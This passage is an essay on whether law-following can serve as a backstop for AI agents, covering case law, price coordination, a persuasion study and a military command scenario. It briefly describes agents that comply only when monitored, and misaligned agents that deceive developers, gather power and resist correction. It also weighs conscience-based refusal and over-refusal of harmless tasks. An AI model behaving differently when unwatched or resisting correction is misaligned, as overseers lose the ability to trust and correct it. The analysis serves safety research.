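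Sachdeva and Kolt first asked the models to answer as human respondents. The models' attitudes were mostly similar to one another and to those of the average person in Tyler's studies, but the models diverged sharply on the obligation to obey the law. Sachdeva and Kolt then gave the models a particular background, such as a race or gender, and the answers changed substantially and sometimes followed stereotypes. Finally, they asked about tasks that AI models can carry out in practice. All the models reported near-complete compliance, though some expressed a strong sense of obligation to the law and others were more neutral.

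These are stated attitudes, and near-complete stated compliance is far above the 7 to 54 per cent that Aithos observed. The two projects used different tasks, and Aithos set out to make compliance difficult, so the gap doesn't prove that any model gave a false answer. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's account of itself as evidence that it will follow the law. The second part of the research gives another reason, since answers that change with an assigned identity may reflect the prompt more than the model.

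The four explanations still matter because three of them make the legal constraint depend on another safeguard. If an agent obeys because it expects detection and punishment, a monitoring failure removes both safeguards at once. If it obeys because it thinks the illegal act immoral, the legal constraint fails when values training fails. If it obeys because other agents do, one agent's violation may spread to the rest. A backstop must hold when every other safeguard fails, and the legal constraint could do so only in an agent that treats the law as binding in itself. The nine models also differed most on that attitude.

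Experiments on behaviour could help separate these explanations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out what some of the explanations predict. If deterrence explains compliance, an agent should obey more when penalties are larger or more likely, and the wording of the rule shouldn't matter. If legitimacy explains it, a mandate from a recognised authority should work better than the same constraint presented as a cost. An engineer could test the construction firm's agent by telling it in some trials that nobody logs its web traffic. If it then starts to copy price lists from websites where copying is plainly illegal, its compliance depends on being monitored, and the firm can't count law-following and monitoring as two separate safeguards.

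An agent with a real sense of obligation might also do better where the law is unsettled. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), an AI agent that accepted the law from an internal point of view might try to respect its spirit as well as its letter. Such an agent might leave the price lists alone because it understood the purpose of the ban on unauthorised access. But if the agent relies on its own values to interpret the law's spirit, as Hernandez Delgado argued, the legal constraint would cover more cases but might also fail more often when those values fail.

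Developers could settle these questions by running the legal constraint, the monitor and the human reviewers on the same 1,000 harmful acts and counting how many get past all three. If each misses 10 per cent and their misses are independent, about one act should get through. A result near 50 would be strong evidence that they tend to miss the same acts. The test would have to include acts like copying the price lists. Lawyers disagree about whether those are legal, so the people preparing the test would need to label acts by the harm they do.

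## Harm the law permits and wrongs it requires

A set of test cases labelled by harm will also contain harmful acts that every competent lawyer considers legal. The construction firm's agent breaks no law when it lets the rival miss the closing date, and clearer statutes or a better interpretation of them would not make this illegal. The value of law-following as a backstop therefore depends partly on how much serious harm an agent can do legally.

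### From police shootings to online speech

The phrase "lawful but awful" is common in American arguments about policing. In 2020 an Atlanta police officer shot and killed Rayshard Brooks, who had grabbed an officer's Taser and fired it at the officers as he ran away. A special prosecutor announced that the shooting was objectively reasonable. According to Stanford Law School's *Raising the Standard for Using Force* (2026), Chuck Wexler, head of the Police Executive Research Forum, has called similar incidents lawful but awful because the Supreme Court's standard protects the officers from prosecution and civil liability.

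That standard comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), and the test is whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have seen a need for the force. Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?*, reports that critics call it both vague and unduly deferential to the police. Garrett and Stoughton (2020) agree with critics who say it protects life too little and guides officers poorly. Vagueness and deference are connected, because a vague rule permits a great deal if courts resolve every doubt in favour of the person who acted. Some harm is therefore lawful only because an unsettled question was decided in that person's favour.

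Wexler's organisation recommends that police departments hold themselves to a higher standard than *Graham* requires. Police Chief Magazine describes this as the most controversial of the organisation's 30 principles. Under the recommendation, *Graham* remains the legal floor, and departments adopt a stricter standard above it.

In debates about social media, "lawful but awful" refers to speech that is harmful but legal. *Killing the Messenger* (2025) gives pornography, hate speech and terrorist propaganda as examples, and warns that a duty to carry all legal speech would flood users' feeds with them. Keller's *Lawful but Awful?*, a response to Elon Musk's proposed purchase of Twitter, also rejects such a duty. She prefers "middleware", software that lets users decide how to filter what they see. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, gives a much graver example in its brief *Awful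 but Lawful* (2026). Before the 1994 genocide, licensed Rwandan radio stations called Tutsis "cockroaches". This was legal, and CNTI says it helped make the genocide socially acceptable.

The law permits these things for different reasons. Courts excuse the officer because they are reluctant to second-guess a decision made in seconds, while the US constitution protects hateful speech because its framers didn't trust governments to decide what people may say. The reasons matter for AI agents because a gap that legislators left on purpose needs a different remedy from one they never noticed.

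### Silence and rescue

In February 1815 a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned, before most of the city, that the United States and Britain had made peace. He went straight to a firm selling 111 hogsheads of tobacco. The seller asked whether he had heard any news that might affect the price, and Organ bought the tobacco without mentioning the treaty. The news became public that day, and the price rose by at least 30 per cent. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court said that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, but it sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had actively misled the seller.

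There is a good reason for this rule, because traders who had to share whatever they learned would have less reason to find anything out. The rule also protects the construction firm's agent when it keeps quiet about the closing date. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US tort law also recognises no general duty to avoid accidentally causing other people economic loss.

The law may not even require people to help someone in mortal danger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man urged a visitor to jump into a deep trench of water on his land and then watched him drown. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the man had no legal duty to help. Germany, by contrast, makes it a crime not to give reasonable help in an emergency, so the minimum the law requires depends on the country.

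One argument against a duty to rescue is that the rescuer may have to risk his life or abandon what he was doing. That argument is weak when the bystander is an AI agent that watches a building site through cameras and could call an ambulance in a second. But if Pennsylvania law set the minimum standard for the agent's conduct, the agent would be allowed to finish its paperwork before calling.

### A worm that broke no law

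On 4 May 2000 a computer worm known as the Love Bug began to spread by email under the subject line "ILOVEYOU". It overwrote files, sent itself to the contacts in each victim's address book and reached millions of computers within days. Investigators traced it to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student in Manila. The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program, so prosecutors dropped the case. Legislators passed a law in June, but it didn't apply to what he had done in May.

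An agent that followed only Philippine law could have released the Love Bug worm, whereas US law already made it a crime to damage computers in this way. Kolt and colleagues list several options for whose law an agent should follow: that of the place where its servers are, the place where its user is, or the places where it affects people. Following the law of the places it affects would have stopped an agent from releasing the worm, but it would also make an agent obey the censorship laws of every country that an email could reach. O'Keefe told one critic that he didn't think anyone was close to solving such problems.

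Nobody wanted this gap, so legislators could close it quickly and without much argument, but they had to notice the harm first. A capable agent might find such gaps faster than people notice them. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI that knows all the world's financial information and laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find novel "hacks", including some beyond human comprehension that nobody would realise were happening.

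### High prices without an agreement

Some offences require a particular state of mind or an agreement between parties. US competition law, for example, punishes rivals who agree on a price, but not a firm that merely watches what its rivals charge and charges the same.

Suppose two firms sell steel beams to bridge builders. A beam costs 60 to make, and builders buy 1,000 a month from whichever firm is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 100, each makes a profit of 20,000 a month. A firm that cuts its price to 99 sells every beam and makes 39,000 a month, but only until the other firm responds. If both then charge 65, each makes 2,500.

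A price cut brings in an extra 19,000 before the rival responds when managers review prices once a month, but only about 26 when agents check every hour. In the hourly case, the firm then makes 17,500 a month less than if it had left its price alone. Each agent can work this out from public prices without messaging the other. Neither has any reason to cut, and builders pay 35,000 a month more than they would at the lower price.

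Judging the agents as if they were human doesn't help here, because two managers who kept their prices high in this way would also be acting lawfully, though they would find it harder to sustain. Kolt and colleagues accept that concepts such as intent, which the law developed for human minds, don't necessarily suit AI systems.

### Persuasion beyond human scale

Other rules leave an activity unrestricted because one person can do only so much of it. For example, the law allows campaigners to try to change voters' minds, and for most of history this took many campaigners.

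*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, then rated the statement again. Software randomly assigned a human or an AI model as the persuader, and participants weren't told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

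The human opponents were highly skilled. Some had finished in the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

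| Human persuaders | Change in attitude, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost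 no correlation with how much of what they were told was false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters will give a campaign 14 minutes of attention. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about a single conversation but much weaker evidence about an election. However, an effect that fades within months could still change a vote if the conversation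 took place the day before.

A campaign that stays within the rules on spending and data can hold such conversations legally. Human persuaders would need about 233,000 hours to hold a million of them, which is roughly a year of full-time work for 140 people. Copies of one model could hold them all in the last week of the campaign. A legal constraint that checks each act separately would allow every conversation. *Superintelligence and Law* describes the general danger as rapid decisions by perhaps billions of agents that are "individually benign but collectively destructive". It also notes that corporations and governments have had superhuman capabilities for centuries, and that law has a mixed record of dealing with them.

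### A lawful order for a single terminal

Davidson applies the problem of scale to the military. In his scenario, autonomous units carry out all of the US military's orders without question. Thousands of officers each command a different part of the force, so nobody can direct all of it without their cooperation. An AI system then receives a fully lawful order to bring all the units under one command interface. Whoever held the terminal, including a thief, could direct the entire military without any safeguards.

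Building the terminal doesn't kill anyone or defy a court. If a later user ordered a massacre, a law-following system could refuse, but Davidson's units don't question orders. Even units that questioned orders might struggle to tell whether to obey if the terminal's holder claimed to be the lawful president after a disputed election. The safest time to refuse is earlier, when a system is asked to build the terminal.

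Legislators had little need to forbid such a terminal while armies consisted of people. A general needed soldiers to cooperate, and that need protected the public without any statute. Automation removes that protection without changing the law.

Davidson lists several things that people want from AI, including that it follow instructions, follow the law and avoid concentrating power. An agent that carried out this order would do the first two but help to concentrate power. If it refused, software would have overruled a lawful chain of command. More modestly, the agent could object in writing to the commander and the relevant committees of Congress, and build the terminal only after Congress had approved it. But the law doesn't require that step, so designers would have to add it. A statute that required several officers to authorise any order to the whole force would be better, because an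 agent could then refuse to build the single terminal as plainly illegal.

### Agents that help to move the floor

A law-following agent can lawfully campaign to change the law. Suppose the town accepts a bridge bid only with a safety certificate from an independent engineer. The construction firm's agent won't forge one, but it could write to every councillor, draft a model by-law that lets contractors certify their own work, and talk to the voters in each ward. If the by-law passes, the firm can certify its own unsafe bridge, and the agent will have broken no law.

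Companies do this already, but an agent can do it faster and more cheaply, and may also work for the people who write the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to use it for regulations. An agent in such a role could write lenient rules on cryptocurrency to make its own transactions easier. The article also mentions Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, which several Claude models helped draft.

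Designers can't solve this by tying agents to the law as it stood on a certain date, because the agents would then ignore every later reform, including the good ones. They could forbid an agent to lobby on rules that bind it or its user, but that would go beyond what the law requires and take a useful tool from small groups with a fair complaint about the law. Requiring agents to disclose whom they are lobbying for would interfere less, but it wouldn't help much if the agent could produce more arguments than the by-law's opponents could answer.

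### Laws that require a wrong

In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people to do wrong by commanding "all good citizens" to help federal marshals catch people who had escaped from slavery. It also made it a crime to do the right thing and hide them.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law can require immoral acts. Their own example is mild. They say everyone can think of a government programme they consider it immoral to support with their taxes. When a reader of O'Keefe's 2022 posts objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis, O'Keefe agreed that the problem was tricky. He thought it needed more analysis, drawing on existing work about when breaking the law is morally permissible.

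The answer depends partly on how designers build the floor. If it contains only prohibitions, the agent never has to help a marshal, because the floor doesn't prohibit declining. *Superintelligence and Law* argues for a legally aligned agent that also fulfils its positive legal obligations. Such an agent would join the search. A floor of prohibitions is safer here, although it leaves out some useful duties, such as a bank's duty to report suspicious transactions.

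The ban on hiding people remains, and an agent bound by it would turn away a fugitive whom a decent person in 1850 might have hidden. Designers could let the agent's conscience override the legal constraint, but the constraint would then depend on the agent's values, which may themselves have failed.

Suppose breaking the law is justified in one task in 100,000, and the agent always recognises such a task. But in one ordinary task in 1,000, it wrongly concludes that conscience requires it to break the law, perhaps because a user has told it a moving story. In 100,000 tasks it will break the law about 101 times, and about 100 of those will be mistakes. Now suppose the agent works, with the same error rate, under a regime so vicious that one task in ten calls for disobedience. In 100,000 tasks it will break the law rightly 10,000 times and wrongly about 90 times.

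The case for an override therefore depends on what kind of government the agent will work under, which its designers may not know. Adding one as a precaution wouldn't help much, because a regime that controlled the model would remove the override first.

A narrower rule would let an agent refuse tasks on grounds of conscience but never do what the law forbids. An agent with bad values could then be unhelpful, sometimes dangerously, but couldn't cite its conscience to excuse a crime. The fugitive would still have to find a human to hide him, which would become harder as agents took over more of the work. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents could enforce laws so completely that people could no longer resist unjust ones through civil disobedience. Designers should therefore be most reluctant to give agents enforcement work in areas where it matters most that those agents obey the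 law.

A country can also exclude its worst laws from the floor, but the Congress that passed the Fugitive Slave Act would not have excluded it.

### How much value alignment the law replaces

O'Keefe and colleagues claim in a footnote that law-following solves most of the problems that value alignment aims to solve. If they are right, the harm that law permits would matter less, but they don't say whether "most" refers to the number of harmful acts or to their severity.

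The claim is most plausible for deliberate misuse. Extortion, murder, forgery and sabotage are among the worst things a user could order, and all are illegal. The claim looks weaker for the misaligned agents the article describes, which may deceive their developers, accumulate money and power, and resist correction. A human employee can legally flatter her boss, save her salary, buy shares, make influential friends and hire a lawyer to fight her dismissal. Fraud or breaking into the company's computers would be illegal, but an agent that wanted power would still have many legal ways to pursue it.

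The Love Bug, the price of steel beams, the million conversations and the terminal are further counterexamples, although a sensible choice of jurisdiction would deal with the Love Bug. They suggest that the claim becomes less true as agents become more capable, because the law permits many things only on the assumption that nobody can do them very fast or all at once. They don't prove that most of the problem lies outside the law, since nobody has counted.

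The article's main text is easier to defend than the footnote because the main text leaves room for other constraints. Developers would be unwise to relax an agent's values based on the footnote.

### Clear rules or wide ones

Legislators can outlaw a harm that the law now permits. For example, the persuasion experiments suggest limiting automated campaigners to about 50 words every 90 seconds, the rate at which the AI did no better than the coached debaters. An agent could follow this rule without any theory of interpretation. But the rule wouldn't limit the number of conversations, and it would slow down an agent patiently explaining how to register to vote. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, argues that courts have rightly struck down laws that let the government set new rules for online speech, and that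 indirect attempts to reach "lawful but awful" speech have similar problems. A limit on speed might fare better because it doesn't depend on what anyone says.

A precise rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a statute allowed the beam sellers' agents to change prices only once a day, undercutting would earn about 630 before the rival responded, instead of 26. That is still very small compared with a loss of 17,500 a month.

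Developers can train values into an agent without waiting for a statute. An agent that cared about the rival could mention the closing date today, and one that disliked concentrated power could object to the terminal. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* ranks work on what characters AI systems should have among the most valuable things people can do, partly because character affects how concentrated power becomes. In its view, the main counterargument is that competitive pressure will override whatever developers decide. The construction firm's owner, for instance, may switch to an agent that says nothing. Values training also raises the old worry about developers' power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

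Broad legal standards might cover more harm without relying on a developer's values, but each of the familiar ones has limits. The duty of good faith mostly protects the other party to a contract, so it doesn't help a rival bidder. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes loyalty to the people he serves, not to strangers. Reasonable care mainly covers physical injury. A better candidate is the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices, which applies even without an agreement or an intent to deceive. But a broader standard settles fewer questions in advance.

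The invented figures below compare three floors. Each agent faces 100 harmful acts and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Floor | Harmful acts clearly forbidden | Harmful acts in doubt | Harmful acts clearly permitted | Harmless acts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of grave crimes | 60 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| The same list plus specific statutes | 70 | 8 | 22 | 15 |
| The same list plus a duty to act fairly | 65 | 33 | 2 | 150 |

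The duty to act fairly leaves only 2 harmful acts clearly permitted, but it puts the legality of most of the others in doubt. An agent that goes ahead when in doubt commits 40 harmful acts under the list of crimes, 30 with the specific statutes and 35 with the duty to act fairly. An agent that refuses when in doubt commits 35, 22 and 2 respectively, but under the duty to act fairly it also refuses 150 harmless tasks.

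A wide standard is therefore worth adding where little is lost by refusing or the possible harm is enormous. It would suit an agent that controls weapons better than one that writes advertisements. For most commercial work, specific statutes do better in this example, if somebody keeps them up to date. A wide standard also gives more power to whoever interprets it, and *Graham* illustrates the risk. Its reasonableness test could in principle condemn a great many police shootings, but Wexler complains that it excuses them.

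### The price of freedom

O'Keefe and colleagues write that many immoral acts are legal, "often rightfully so". Liberals have long argued that people need room to make their own choices, including bad ones, and that a state strong enough to prevent all unkindness would do worse things than it prevented. On this view, a free society has to accept some lawful harm.

The liberal argument doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because it rests on the value of people running their own lives. When an agent strikes a hard bargain, it doesn't express its own freedom in the same way, but it may express the user's. A voter who wants help with a savage but lawful pamphlet loses something if every available agent refuses, even if nobody stops her from writing it alone. So the argument indirectly protects agents when they help people do what those people could lawfully have done themselves.

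It is less clear whether the liberal defence of free argument protects things that no person could have done alone. A million simultaneous conversations go well beyond the traditional freedom to argue with the neighbours, but the printing press also let one person reach thousands, and liberals defended it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Scale alone is a poor reason to forbid something, but it is a good reason to ask whether the old permission still makes sense.

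The argument fails almost completely for government agents. Officials hold their powers for the public's benefit and have no personal right to use them harshly, which is why a police department can demand more of its officers than *Graham* does. An agent that declines to let an army be controlled from a single terminal infringes nobody's liberty.

The liberal's distrust of authority applies to AI, perhaps more strongly than before, since a few companies could decide what nearly every agent will refuse. Keller's preference for giving users control suggests one way to reduce lawful harm without giving anyone that power. People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, but an agent working for the listener could check all 37 claims before the next message arrived, and both sides would stay free to speak. This would protect only people who had such an agent,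 and it wouldn't help the rival bidder, who doesn't know there is anything to check.
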